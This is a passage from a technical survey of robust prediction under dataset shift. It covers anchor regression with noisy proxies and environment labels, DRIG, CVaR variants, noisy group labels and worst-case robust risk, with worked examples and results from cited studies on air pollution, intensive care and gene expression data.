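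Other users may have no particular shift in mind and want to know which shifts would increase their model's error. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) describes a method that uses only training data to search a bounded family of shifts for the one that increases the error most. In one example, a model predicts disease partly from whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, and the developer specifies how far the odds of ordering the test may change for sick and for healthy patients. Without such a bound, the worst case would be an unrealistic hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. The method also works for nonlinear models, but it evaluates predictors rather than training them, and the variables whose behaviour shifts must be recorded.

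### The air pollution experiment

For their test on real data, Oberst and colleagues predicted the concentration of fine particulate matter (PM2.5) in the air. The data (Chen, 2016, *PM2.5 Data of Five Chinese Cities*) contain hourly pollution and weather readings from Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou, Chengdu and Shenyang for 2010 to 2015, though most of the usable readings are from 2013 onwards. The researchers averaged the readings from the monitoring sites within each city and took the logarithm of the concentration. The predictors were dew point, humidity, pressure, wind and precipitation.

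Pollution in these cities is seasonal, so the researchers trained on three seasons and tested on the fourth, repeating this for every season in every city to get 20 scenarios. Temperature served as the proxy, available in training but not for individual predictions at test. To compare one proxy with two, they made two noisier copies of temperature, W and Z, by adding independent Gaussian noise until temperature accounted for 90% of each copy's variance.

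They chose λ between 0 and 40 by leaving out one training season at a time, using data from 2013. This procedure chose λ = 40 in 9 scenarios and λ = 0, which is least squares, in the other 11. They reused these values for the noisy copies. The targeted methods do not use λ, but they do use the mean and variance of temperature, or of its copies, in the test season.

The main results cover the 9 scenarios with λ = 40, and the supplement gives averages over all 20. Errors are mean squared errors of the logarithm. The best and worst cases are differences from least squares, so a negative number is an improvement.

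| Method | Mean error, 9 scenarios | Better than least squares | Best case | Worst case | Mean error, all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.537 | – | – | – | 0.457 |
| Least squares with temperature, also at test | 0.536 | 5 of 9 | −0.028 | 0.026 | 0.455 |
| Least squares with the test season's mean temperature | 0.569 | 4 of 9 | −0.072 | 0.150 | 0.474 |
| Proxy anchor regression, temperature | 0.531 | 6 of 9 | −0.041 | 0.006 | 0.454 |
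| Proxy anchor regression, W | 0.531 | 6 of 9 | −0.037 | 0.006 | 0.454 |
| Cross-proxy anchor regression, W and Z | 0.531 | 6 of 9 | −0.039 | 0.007 | 0.454 |
| Targeted, temperature | 0.525 | 8 of 9 | −0.061 | 0.001 | 0.450 |
| Targeted, W | 0.529 | 8 of 9 | −0.038 | 0.001 | 0.452 |
| Targeted, W and Z | 0.526 | 7 of 9 | −0.059 | 0.001 | 0.450 |

The third row is targeting with Σ_v = 0. It trains on temperature and the other predictors, then fills in the test season's average temperature for every hour, as if temperature did not vary within a season. It has the largest single gain in the table but also by far the largest loss, and its average is worse than that of least squares. The targeted methods use the variance as well as the mean, and they never did noticeably worse than least squares, with a worst loss of 0.003 over all 20 scenarios.

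The largest gains came in summer in Beijing. There, proxy anchor regression increased the coefficients of humidity and dew point, while the targeted method reduced them and lowered the intercept from 4.087 to 3.885, which corresponds to predicting about 18% less pollution under average conditions.

### Limits of the experiment

The gains are small. In the 9 scenarios, proxy anchor regression reduced the mean error by about 1%, and targeting with temperature reduced it by about 2%. Over all 20 scenarios, the reductions were 0.7% and 1.5%. Predicted concentrations in the 9 scenarios were typically off by a factor of about 2.08 with least squares and 2.06 with the best targeted method. The tables give no standard errors.

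Much of the average gain also comes from one scenario, summer in Beijing. For targeting with temperature, the nine differences add up to about 0.108, and this scenario contributes 0.061. For proxy anchor regression, it contributes 0.041 of a total of about 0.054. Without it, the average improvement would fall to roughly 0.006 for targeting and 0.002 for proxy anchor regression.

Reporting the 9 scenarios separately makes sense for the penalised methods, which are identical to least squares in the other 11, but less sense for the targeted methods, which differ from least squares in all 20. In the 11 omitted scenarios, targeting with temperature improved on least squares by only about 0.003 on average, so the main table makes it look better than it would across all 20. The comparison also gave the targeted methods information about the test season that the penalised methods did not have. Someone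 predicting next summer's pollution would have to forecast that information, although past summers would probably provide a good forecast.

The experiment can hardly show a difference between using one proxy and using two. At a reliability of 0.9, a single proxy with λ = 40 acts like a recorded anchor with λ = 36, which in the running example would change b only from 0.976 to 0.974. As expected from so small a change, all three penalised versions have the same average error. Targeting is more sensitive to noise, and its average errors follow the order that the theory predicts, with 0.529 for one noisy copy, 0.526 for two and 0.525 for temperature itself. But these differences are tiny, and the one-copy version beat least squares in more scenarios than the two-copy version did. The data and code are public, with the code in clinicalml's *proxy-anchor-regression* repository, so anyone could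 repeat the comparison with noisier copies. At a reliability of 0.4, for example, targeting with one copy would make only 40% of the required correction for the mean.

W and Z are copies of temperature with randomly generated noise added, so their errors are independent of each other and of the weather. This independence is the hardest assumption to meet in practice, and it holds here only if temperature itself is the anchor variable. If the anchor variable is the season, temperature is already an imperfect proxy for it, and both copies share its error. A warm spell in winter makes both copies indicate a later season, and crossing them does not remove that error. The same spell may change humidity and wind, so the error is probably also correlated with the noise in X, which the theorems for one and two proxies both rule out.

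## Environment labels and annotations as coarse proxies

Most datasets include a rough label for where or when the records were collected, such as a hospital, a region or a year. Such a label measures the factor behind a shift only indirectly. Patients at one hospital may have lower incomes on average than those at another, but each hospital treats both rich and poor patients. Researchers often use the label as the anchor variable. Because it is a noisy proxy for an unrecorded A, the theorem for a single proxy shows how much protection it gives.

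### What a label measures

Let W contain one indicator for each environment, equal to 1 for records from that environment and 0 otherwise. We regress W on A and call the slopes Γ and the remainder u, which makes u uncorrelated with A. The single-proxy proof then requires only that W be uncorrelated with the noise ε. For a hospital label, this means every noise term averages zero in every hospital.

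The best linear prediction of A from these indicators is the average of A in each environment, a_e. If environment e supplies a share w_e of the records, the protected set is

E[vv'] ≤ E[AA'] + λ Σ w_e a_e a_e'

The sum is the between-environment second moment of A. Variation in A within environments gets no extra protection, however large λ is.

In the running example, X and Y are both A plus noise of variance 1. Suppose the records come from two equally common hospitals, and the average of A is −0.45 in one and 0.45 in the other, so the hospital explains 20% of A's variance. At λ = 5, the bound on the second moment of A is 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2, compared with 6 if A were recorded.

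Treating the hospital as the anchor variable gives the same predictor. All variation within hospitals then counts as noise, and the guarantee lets the differences between hospital averages grow by a factor of 1 + λ. The bound is again 2, since 0.8 + 6 × 0.2 = 2. The guarantee does not cover a sixfold increase in the second moment of income itself.

If the user enters a year label as a number, W picks up only a linear trend in A. With a separate indicator for each year, W also picks up a rise followed by a fall.

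The condition on the noise fails if the label depends on the outcome. For example, if small hospitals transfer deteriorating patients to a university hospital, the hospital label depends partly on the noise in Y. The predictor can then converge to the wrong coefficient as λ grows, as with any contaminated proxy.

### Wrong labels

If a random 10% of the records have the wrong hospital label, the difference between the two average values of A is multiplied by 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8. The variance that the label explains is multiplied by 0.8², so it falls from 0.20 to 0.128, and the bound falls to 1.64.

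| Anchor or proxy, λ = 5 | Largest m covered | b | Error at m = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recorded | 6.00 | 0.86 | 1.86 |
| Hospital label | 2.00 | 0.67 | 2.11 |
| Hospital label, 10% wrong | 1.64 | 0.62 | 2.25 |
| None (least squares) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.75 |

Given a second copy of the label with independent mistakes, the cross-proxy method would bring the bound back to 2, but not to 6, because neither copy contains information about differences within a hospital.

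Random label errors lower the bound more when one environment is rare. If one of two hospitals treats only 5% of the patients and the difference between hospitals still explains 20% of A's variance, mislabeling 10% of records reduces the bound from 2 to 1.25. About two thirds of the records labeled as the small hospital's then come from the large one.

### Labels with few records each

Finer labels, such as wards instead of hospitals, explain more of A's variance. But each ward has fewer records, so the estimate of its mean residual is less accurate. If μ is the true mean residual in an environment with n records, and σ² is the variance of the residual there, the estimated mean satisfies

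E[(estimated mean)²] = μ² + σ²/n

The penalty therefore includes some ordinary noise, as Londschien points out. When all environments have n records, the noise makes the method behave as if the user had chosen a penalty weight of

λ(n − 1)/(n + λ)

This stays below n − 1 however large λ is. In Londschien's notation, where the weight is 1 + λ, the cap is n.

Suppose 10,000 records could carry any of the labels below, listed from coarsest to finest. The shares of variance are assumed for illustration.

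| Label | Share of A's variance explained | Records per label | Largest m covered, λ = 5 | λ = 50 | λ without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 20% | 5,000 | 2.00 | 10.90 | 1,001 |
| Ward | 40% | 100 | 2.89 | 14.20 | 40.6 |
| Ward and week | 60% | 10 | 2.80 | 5.50 | 6.4 |
| Ward and hour | 80% | 2 | 1.57 | 1.77 | 1.8 |
| Individual record | 100% | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

If every record has its own label, the method is exactly least squares. At λ = 5 and λ = 50, the ward label gives the largest bound, although it explains less than half of A's variance. As λ goes to infinity, the hospital label covers much larger shifts, because each hospital has far more records. Rater identity in preference data would have the same limitation if most raters judged only a few responses.

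Londschien suggests subtracting an estimate of σ²/n from each squared mean. This removes the bias but makes the objective non-convex, so an optimiser may not find the best solution.

### Hospital databases as labels

The largest test of such labels is the intensive-care study by Londschien and colleagues. The researchers predicted two blood values, creatinine and lactate, and two related emergencies, acute kidney injury and circulatory failure. They used six of the nine databases, from the United States, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Austria, for training, and tested on each of these after training on the other five. They reserved the other three for testing because they expected these to differ most: a group of Chicago-area hospitals with sparser data, a Chinese children's hospital, and a Chinese hospital's records of patients with suspected infections.

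With five or six databases in training, the averages can differ in at most four or five directions, while the models used 100 to 200 predictors. The guarantee covers only shifts that leave any part of A outside those directions at its training level.

At the children's hospital, the penalty reduced the squared error in predicting creatinine by about 3%, one of the largest improvements in the study. Even with the penalty, though, the outside data were of little use there, because a model trained on fewer than 100 of the hospital's own patients would have matched the improved predictor. For five of the six training databases, it would have taken about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients to match a model trained on data from elsewhere.

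The researchers also tried three other labels for predicting lactate. The first combined the database with the ward, insurance, admission type and year, the second was the patient's identity, and the third was the set of diagnosis codes, which hospitals usually assign at the end of a stay. With every label, some positive λ improved the linear predictions for the Salzburg database, the Chicago hospitals and the children's hospital.

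The result for diagnosis codes is surprising because the codes probably depend on the outcome, which breaks the condition on the noise. Londschien and colleagues conclude that the method tolerates some violations. In the linear model, contamination does little harm at moderate λ and can help by chance, so the result does not show that such labels are safe at large λ. The improvement also depends on choosing a good λ, and a user could not check that choice without outcomes from the new hospital.

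The patient labels should be close to the limit described above. The six training databases contain about 1.1 million lactate records from 137,000 patients, or roughly 8 per patient. If every patient had 8 records, the effective value of 1 + λ could not exceed 8.

Setting λ from the expected shift was also difficult because the best value of 1 + λ depended on the ordinary regularisation of the linear model. When the researchers made that regularisation ten times stronger, the best value fell by a factor of about ten, and they know of no explanation. Their version based on decision trees often improved predictions too, but the worst-case guarantee does not extend to it.

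### Differences in spread

Anchor regression uses only the differences in average residuals between environments. If patients at two hospitals have the same average income but one hospital serves a more unequal district, the hospital label explains none of the variance in income and the method reduces to least squares.

Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, developed a method that also uses differences in spread. It is called DRIG, for distributional robustness via invariant gradients. It requires a reference environment in which the combined effect of noise and shifts has the smallest second moment in every direction. The objective is the squared error in that environment plus 1 + λ times the average amount by which the error elsewhere exceeds it. If only A changes between environments, and T₀ is the second moment of A in the reference environment, the robustness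 set is

E[vv'] ≤ E[AA'] + λ(E[AA'] − T₀)

Suppose A has mean zero in two equally common hospitals, with variance 0.5 in one and 1.5 in the other. At λ = 5, DRIG covers second moments up to 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5 and gives b = 0.78. Its error at m = 6 is 1.90, compared with 2.75 for both least squares and anchor regression.

In an example from the paper, X shifts in the second of two environments by a random amount with mean 0.5 and variance 1. The mean accounts for a fifth of the shift's second moment. The causal coefficient is 2, and least squares on the pooled data estimates it as 2.31. With 1 + λ = 5, the paper's formulas give estimates of 2.24 for anchor regression and 2.12 for DRIG.

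The extra protection depends on the reference environment. In the earlier example with averages of −0.45 and 0.45, the second moment of A is 1 in both hospitals, so E[AA'] − T₀ is zero and DRIG reduces to least squares, while anchor regression covers second moments up to 2. To use the difference in averages, the user would have to subtract one hospital's average from every variable, which makes that hospital the reference.

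DRIG also treats any change in noise as part of the shift. Suppose A has the same distribution in both hospitals, but the noise in X has variance 1 in one and 2 in the other. Least squares gives b = 0.4, while DRIG at λ = 5 gives b = 0.2 because it guards against even noisier measurements of X. If A's second moment later rises to 6 while the noise stays at its average level, the error is 4.90 for DRIG and 3.40 for least squares. Differences in spread are therefore useful only if the user has reason to think they come from the factor that will shift.

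Differences in spread also explain the earlier example from *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, in which anchor regression with an environment label does not reach the causal coefficients. X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, so the causal coefficients are 1 and 0. An unrecorded shift with mean 3 and variance 1 acts on X₁ in one environment, and another with mean 1 and variance 1 acts on X₂ in the other. Many pairs of coefficients give the two environments equal mean residuals, and as λ grows, anchor regression approaches the one with the smallest pooled error. The paper's own method compares all the second moments of X and Y between the two environments. This gives one equation for each coefficient, and the solution is the causal pair.

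Anchor regression can still be useful for prediction when it doesn't recover the causal coefficients. Its guarantee still holds for larger shifts in the direction of the mean difference, but it gives no extra protection against shifts in other directions, such as one that affects X₂ alone.

The same paper tested its method on gene activity in single human cells. The researchers trained on untreated cells and on cells with one of four genes experimentally altered, then tested on 417 other interventions. Least squares was more accurate than the new method in about 75% of the tests when trained on all 12,605 cells, but the new method was more accurate in 77% when training used only 100 cells from each environment. Using the environments more fully therefore doesn't guarantee better predictions, even when the shifts are real interventions.

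### Rare environments

When large shifts are confined to a few small hospitals, the user can turn to Londschien's alternative of averaging the penalty over only the worst fraction α of the environments. The method is called CVaR anchor regression, after conditional value at risk, a term from finance for the average loss in the worst cases. Written for a label as a proxy, with C for the average covariance of A within environments, the robustness set contains every v for which

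E[vv'] ≤ C + (1 + λ) Σ q_e a_e a_e'

for some weights q_e that sum to 1, with no q_e larger than w_e/α. If α is 1, the only possible weights are the w_e themselves, and the set is that of ordinary anchor regression. If α is no larger than the share of the smallest environment, all the weight can go to any one environment. The method then covers the average shift of every training environment even at λ = 0.

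With one anchor variable, choosing a smaller α in CVaR anchor regression has the same effect as raising λ. The CVaR version helps when A has several components and the rare shifts point in an unusual direction. It doesn't help when the shifts have an elliptical distribution, such as a Gaussian, because it then has the same range of solutions as ordinary anchor regression, and its estimates vary more from sample to sample.

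Small environments are a problem here too. Their mean residuals are the noisiest, so the worst fraction may consist of hospitals that look shifted only by chance.

Londschien applied the method to fares for about 6 million New York taxi trips in July 2019, using the 261 pickup zones as labels. The test data were trips from April 2020, during the pandemic. Lowering α and λ together reduced the average error in the worst tenth of zones while leaving the overall average about the same. This also worked for decision trees and a neural network, but the theorem covers only the linear model.

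### Annotators who guess the missing factor

If no useful label exists, people can sometimes supply one. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations*, Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang (2020) asked crowdworkers what else might explain an example's outcome. One might suggest, for instance, that an underweight patient with heart disease is a smoker. They converted the written answers into vectors and trained a model to perform well on every sufficiently large subgroup defined by the inputs and the answers. The model needs no annotations at deployment.

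These annotators see the outcome, which appears to violate the assumptions of the theorems for one and two proxies. The running example shows when seeing the outcome is harmless. Suppose all variables are Gaussian and an annotator guesses A from X and Y.

- If each guess is a random draw from the true distribution of A given X and Y, then W, X and Y have the same joint distribution as A, X and Y. The method gives the same result as with A recorded, and the bound at λ = 5 is 6.
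- If the annotator always gives the best single guess, (X + Y)/3, then W varies less than A but has the same covariance with the residual. The penalty is 1.5 times too large, and the bound is 8.5.
- If the annotator looks only at the outcome and guesses Y/2, the method gives b = 1.33. Its error at m = 6 is 3.44, which is worse than the 2.75 of least squares.

The annotator therefore has to know how the missing factor relates to both the inputs and the outcome, which cannot be learned from the recorded data. Srivastava and colleagues rely on people's common sense for this knowledge. The same requirement would apply to a language model that guesses a rater's expertise from a response and its rating.

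Their theorem limits the harm from imperfect annotations. If R* is the lowest worst-case loss that any model could achieve with the true factor, a model trained on the annotations exceeds it by at most

R*(K_f K_g − 1) + (LM/α)(A_f K_g + A_g)

K_f and K_g are the most that translating the true factor into the annotations, and back, can stretch distances. A_f and A_g are the average distances between the translated and actual distributions, given the inputs and outcome. M is the largest possible loss, L limits how sharply the loss can vary between similar examples, and α is the share of the smallest subgroup that the user wants to protect. Halving α doubles the second term, so protecting smaller groups requires better annotations. A user cannot calculate the bound without knowing the true factor.

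The method improved results by 5 to 10% in recognising rotated handwritten digits, and by 1.5 to 5% in an analysis of New York police stops in which location was the missing factor.

### Noisy group labels in classification

Researchers usually measure a classifier's robustness by its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where it does worst. A group combines a class with a background attribute, for example blond men in photographs where most blond people are women. If developers know the attribute, they can give rare groups more weight in training or remove examples from common ones.

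Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, studied the effect of wrong attribute labels. Their theorem covers retraining only a model's last, linear layer with squared loss. It assumes two classes, two attributes, two equally rare minority groups, and symmetric distributions that differ only in their means. Under these and some further geometric conditions, the advantage of reweighting shrinks steadily as the share of flipped attribute labels rises, and vanishes at 50%.

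The cause is the same as for the rare hospital. If each minority group makes up a share π of the data and a fraction p of the attribute labels are wrong, its apparent share is

(1 − p)π + p(1/2 − π)

If a minority group makes up 2% of the data and 10% of the group labels are wrong, 6.6% of examples carry that group's label, and almost three quarters of those belong to the majority. If a developer removes examples until each of the four groups appears to make up 25% of the data, the true share of each minority group would be only 6.9%, by the paper's formula.

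Tests on image and text data mostly followed this pattern. On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which negation words often accompany contradictions, 10% wrong labels removed nearly all of the label-based methods' advantage over ordinary retraining. On Waterbirds, which shows birds against land or water, even heavy noise had little effect because the retraining data were already balanced. A method that infers the minority examples without using the labels matched or outperformed the label-based methods at 10% noise on several datasets, but it needed a small set of correctly labelled examples to choose its settings.

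Labels inferred by a model may be more accurate than these noise levels suggest. *Rank2Replace* (2026) compared true environment labels with labels from vision-language models, using five established robust training methods. With true labels, the best accuracy was 75.3% on average across groups and 62.5% in the worst group. With inferred labels, the best results were 74.8% and 61.3%. Randomly corrupting half of the labels instead lowered worst-group accuracy by 4 to 19 points, depending on the method. A vision-language model's mistakes are unlikely to be random, so random corruption may not predict how such labels would affect accuracy on other data.

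The effect of noise also differs widely between datasets. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) used group labels while compressing training data into a few artificial examples. With 50% label noise, its measure of unfairness between groups rose from 13% to 18% on coloured digits, but from 16% to 38% on another dataset.

Errors in the class labels are a separate problem. *Improving Group Robustness Under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that these errors mislead methods that look for minority groups among high-loss examples. In a text classification experiment, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) found that invariant risk minimisation, which seeks features whose relation to the class is the same in every environment, was largely insensitive to class-label errors. That experiment did not corrupt the environment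 labels the method relies on.

Some group labels are missing because people choose not to disclose them. For this case, Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, train against the worst allowed assignment of unlabelled examples to groups. An allowed assignment keeps the known labels and roughly matches the known or estimated size of each group. If the true assignment is allowed, the minimum of this objective is at least as high as the minimum under the true labels.

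The probability that the allowed group assignments include the true one depends on the sample size. With two groups and 10,000 examples, of which a random 1,000 have group labels, the paper's formula gives a probability of at least 98.6% if the allowed group shares may differ from the estimated ones by 7 percentage points. The calculation assumes that labels are missing completely at random, which is doubtful if members of one group are less willing to disclose their membership. Allowing a larger difference in the shares can compensate for some of this error. The result also concerns the loss on the training data, so it does not guarantee a neural network's accuracy on new examples.

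## Shifts that leave no trace in any recorded variable

Proxies and labels extend the robustness set only in directions of A with which they are correlated. Suppose the health study records reported income and nothing else about patients' circumstances. Air quality also varied between patients, but independently of income. All the hospitals followed the same treatment guideline, and a hospital that later uses the model may follow a different one. Recording income gives no extra protection against a change in air quality or in the guideline. The training data do reflect the effects of varying air quality, but they contain no information about the effects of a different guideline. A study that did not record income would have a third problem, because A varied but no recorded variable would show how.

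### Variation that no proxy registers

If no proxy registers a direction of A, the only guarantee in that direction is the one least squares gives, whatever the value of λ. This guarantee covers any deployment in which air quality varies no more than it did in training, even if nobody knows how much it varied then.

In the earlier two-component example, X₁ measures A₁ and X₂ measures A₂. Suppose now that A₁ has a proxy of reliability 0.9 and A₂ has no proxy. A shift again raises the second moment of one component from 1 to 6.

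| Predictor | b₁, b₂ | No shift | Shift in A₁ | Shift in A₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.50, 0.50 | 2.00 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| Proxy for A₁ only, λ = 5 | 0.85, 0.50 | 2.24 | 2.36 | 3.49 |
| Proxy for A₁ only, λ without limit | 1.00, 0.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 3.75 |

If only A₂ shifts, the penalised predictors do worse than least squares because their predictions contain more noise from X₁, with no benefit to offset it. Even a poor proxy for A₂, with a reliability of 0.1, would lower the error in the last column from 3.49 to 3.06 at λ = 5.

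### Directions in which A never varied

If every training hospital followed the same guideline, that component of A was constant, and the bound on changes in it is zero for every λ. To see why the data cannot help, add a guideline variable G to the running example, with G = 0 throughout training:

X = A + θ_X G + noise, Y = A + θ_Y G + noise

The effects θ_X and θ_Y can take any values without changing the distribution of the training data. The residual slope on G is θ_Y − bθ_X, so no choice of b limits the error under a new guideline unless the user assumes something about the two effects.

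Adding more hospitals does not help if they all follow the same guideline. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li et al., 2026) studies linear Gaussian data in which some features have a stable relation to the outcome and others do not. If the averages of the unstable features are the same in every environment, the two kinds may be indistinguishable even with unlimited data. A large difference between environments is not sufficient either, because it may leave some directions in feature space almost unchanged. For example, ten hospitals that differ only in average income are less informative than three that differ in both income and air quality.

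The amount of data the user needs depends on how much the environments differ. In one class of shifts, the critical sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the separation between environments, so halving the separation quadruples it. Computation may also be an obstacle. If a certain sparse recovery problem is as hard as assumed, then in some cases an exhaustive search would find the stable direction from a moderate amount of data, but no efficient algorithm could.

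### The worst case over all models that fit

A user who has to predict under unseen shifts can look for the coefficients with the lowest worst-case error over every model that fits the training data. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, work this out for a linear model in which shifts act only on the predictors:

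X = A + η, Y = β'X + ξ

Here A is the shift in X itself, with one component per predictor, and β contains the causal coefficients. The noise terms η and ξ may be correlated because of hidden confounders. The residual slope is β − b, so the causal and invariant coefficients are the same. This model is narrower than the anchor regression model, which also allows A to act directly on Y.

The data determine β only in the directions in which A varied. E[XY] in a shifted environment differs from its value in an environment where A is zero by E[AA']β, which doesn't depend on the component of β in any other direction. Let α be a vector orthogonal to all the directions in which A varied. If we replace β with β + α and adjust the covariance of η and ξ and the variance of ξ to compensate, the means and covariances of X and Y stay the same in every training environment. Each such α therefore gives a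 model that fits the data.

Without a limit on α the worst-case error would be infinite, so the user has to assume that the length of β is at most some number C. If β_S is the part of β that the data determine, the undetermined part has a length of at most

C_ker = √(C² − |β_S|²)

Let R, without an argument, be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the unseen directions in which A may shift at deployment. It has nothing to do with the residual R(b). Let γ' be the largest second moment that the user expects in those directions. The set of shifts is then

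E[vv'] ≤ (1 + λ)E[AA'] + γ'RR'

Kostin and colleagues call the largest error over all these shifts, and over all models that fit, the worst-case robust risk. When environment means or a recorded anchor reveal the training shifts, it equals the anchor regression objective plus one more term:

γ'(C_ker + |R'b|)²

The extra term comes from the residual slope β − b. In the unseen directions, b has length |R'b|, and the undetermined part of β may have length C_ker and point the opposite way. The residual slope in those directions then has length C_ker + |R'b|, and a shift with second moment γ' along it adds γ'(C_ker + |R'b|)² to the error.

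### When to stop using a predictor

A small example shows how this term affects b. Suppose that A did not vary at all in training, that X and Y both have variance 1 and covariance 0.5, and that the user assumes β is between −1 and 1. The worst-case robust risk is then

1 − b + b² + γ'(1 + |b|)²

| γ' | Least squares (b = 0.5) | X not used (b = 0) | Best possible | Best b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
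| 0.25 | 1.31 | 1.25 | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.88 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 12.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0 |

The best coefficient is exactly zero once γ' reaches 0.5. Starting from b = 0, a small increase in b lowers the training error by 1 per unit but raises the last term by 2γ' per unit, because β may have the opposite sign. Using X therefore no longer helps when γ' is at least 0.5. If the user knew that β was 0, the last term would be γ'b², which would shrink b but never make it zero.

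Kostin and colleagues prove that the same happens with several predictors. Above a threshold, the best predictor ignores the unseen directions completely. Their threshold is sufficient but not always exact, and in this example it would be 1 instead of 0.5. Even when the predictor ignores X, the lowest achievable worst-case error keeps growing in proportion to γ', at a rate of C_ker², because X may still affect Y.

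Anchor regression is nearly optimal when the unseen shifts are very small. When they are larger, the worst-case errors of anchor regression, DRIG (which also uses differences in spread between environments) and least squares usually grow faster than the best achievable rate. If the deployment shift is entirely in new directions, anchor regression has no advantage over least squares.

The advice to drop X depends on the assumed range for β. If the user knew that β was between 0 and 1, the best coefficient in the example would be 0.5 for every γ', and at γ' = 5 its worst-case error would be 2.00 instead of 12.00. Kostin and colleagues' bound limits only the length of β and does not use knowledge about signs. The data cannot determine C, just as they cannot determine the reliability of a single proxy.

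### A test on gene expression

Kostin and colleagues tested the approach on gene activity in single human cells. They predicted the activity of each of the 28 genes that were always active in untreated cells, using the three genes most strongly related to it as predictors. Each target gene had three training sets, each combining 10,691 untreated cells with 20 cells in which one of the three predictor genes had been suppressed. Each training set had four test sets, in which 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the cells came from experiments that suppressed one of the other two predictor genes, a shift absent from training.

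Anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest errors when the test set contained no unseen shifts, but did worse than least squares when it contained any. In that case, the predictor based on the worst-case robust risk did better than all three. Its advantage grew with the share of unseen shifts, and its error stayed relatively stable as the shifts became stronger.

The ranking agrees with the theory, although gene activity may not follow the linear model. The experiment used fixed parameter values, with C_ker = 1 for the proposed method and a penalty equivalent to λ = 49 for anchor regression and DRIG. Such a large penalty reduces these two methods' accuracy considerably in exchange for protection against the one shift seen in training. A smaller λ might have kept them closer to least squares on the unseen shifts, so the test does not show that a well-tuned anchor regression would have done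 worse than least squares.

### Data with no proxy and no labels

When A varied in training but the dataset contains only X and Y, the only guarantee is again the one for least squares. Extending it would require knowing which relations in the data are stable, and *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that pooled data alone are not enough to identify them.

Their example has two features and an outcome, each equal to 0 or 1. The data come in equal parts from two environments. The table gives the probability that each feature equals the outcome, under two processes.

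| Process | Feature | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | X₁ (stable) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| First | X₂ | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Second | X₁ | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Second | X₂ (stable) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

In both processes, whether one feature equals the outcome is independent of whether the other does. The pooled probability that both features equal the outcome is therefore 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375 in each process, and the other combinations match too. Because the pooled data have the same distribution under both processes, no method can use them to tell the processes apart, however large the sample. With environment labels, the user would see at once which feature is stable.

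The most accurate predictor on the pooled data always follows X₂ and is right 85% of the time. Suppose that at deployment the unstable feature equals the outcome only 10% of the time. Following X₂ would then be right 10% of the time under the first process and 85% under the second. Following X₁ would be right 75% of the time under the first process and 10% under the second. Lin and colleagues prove that such a second process exists for pooled data in general.

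### Inferring the environments

Researchers had already proposed methods that create their own environment labels. The best known is EIIL, introduced in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021; first released in 2020). It first trains an ordinary classifier as a reference model. It then splits the training examples into two environments so that the relation between the reference model's output and the true class differs as much as possible between them. Finally, it trains a new model to perform well in both environments, for example with invariant risk minimisation.

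If the reference model relies only on an unstable feature, the best division puts the examples where that feature agrees with the class in one environment and the rest in the other. The feature's relation to the class then reverses between environments, so the final model learns to ignore it. On Waterbirds, the division largely separated birds photographed against their usual background from the others, and worst-group accuracy was 18% higher than with ordinary training.

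Creager and colleagues acknowledge that the best division requires knowing either the unstable feature or a reference model that extracts it. Lin and colleagues showed what can happen without this knowledge, using two sets of coloured handwritten digits modelled on the two processes above. The stable feature is the digit's shape in the standard set and its colour in the mirrored set. In both sets, colour predicts the class better than shape during training. The table gives the percentage accuracy after the relation between the unstable feature and the class has changed.

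| Method | Environment labels | Shape stable | Colour stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

On the standard set, EIIL performs as well as the method that has environment labels, but it fails on the mirrored set. It effectively assumes that whatever an ordinary model learns most readily is unstable. This assumption may be reasonable for image backgrounds, but whether it holds depends on the application, and the training data cannot confirm it.

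*Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) assigns environments to recorded trajectories of physical systems, even when the number of environments is unknown. All the observations in a trajectory share one environment, so a trajectory contains information about its environment that a single labeled input does not.

### Auxiliary information that makes up for missing labels

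Lin and colleagues' own method needs an additional recorded variable, such as the time or place of an observation. It learns how to divide the data into environments using only that variable, and chooses the division that makes unstable features easiest to detect. Under some further assumptions, the method finds the stable features if the additional variable meets two conditions, and it can fail if either is violated:

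- Once the stable features are known, the variable contains no further information about the outcome.
- For every unstable feature, some division of the data based on the variable changes the feature's relation to the outcome.

The first condition excludes any variable that is caused by the outcome or directly causes it, although anchor regression allows direct causes. EIIL violates the condition because it assigns each training example to an environment separately and can therefore use the example's outcome. At the extreme, it could put all the positive examples in one environment and all the negative ones in the other, which would make even a stable feature look unstable. A proxy affected by the outcome causes a similar problem for anchor regression.

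In one test, researchers trained models to predict whether people in photographs were smiling, using data in which they had made smiling correlate with gender. They withheld the gender labels and used other annotations, such as age and glasses, as the additional variables. In the worst test setting, accuracy was 47.6% with ordinary training. It was the same with one annotation, but rose to 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. A method given the gender labels reached 75.0%.

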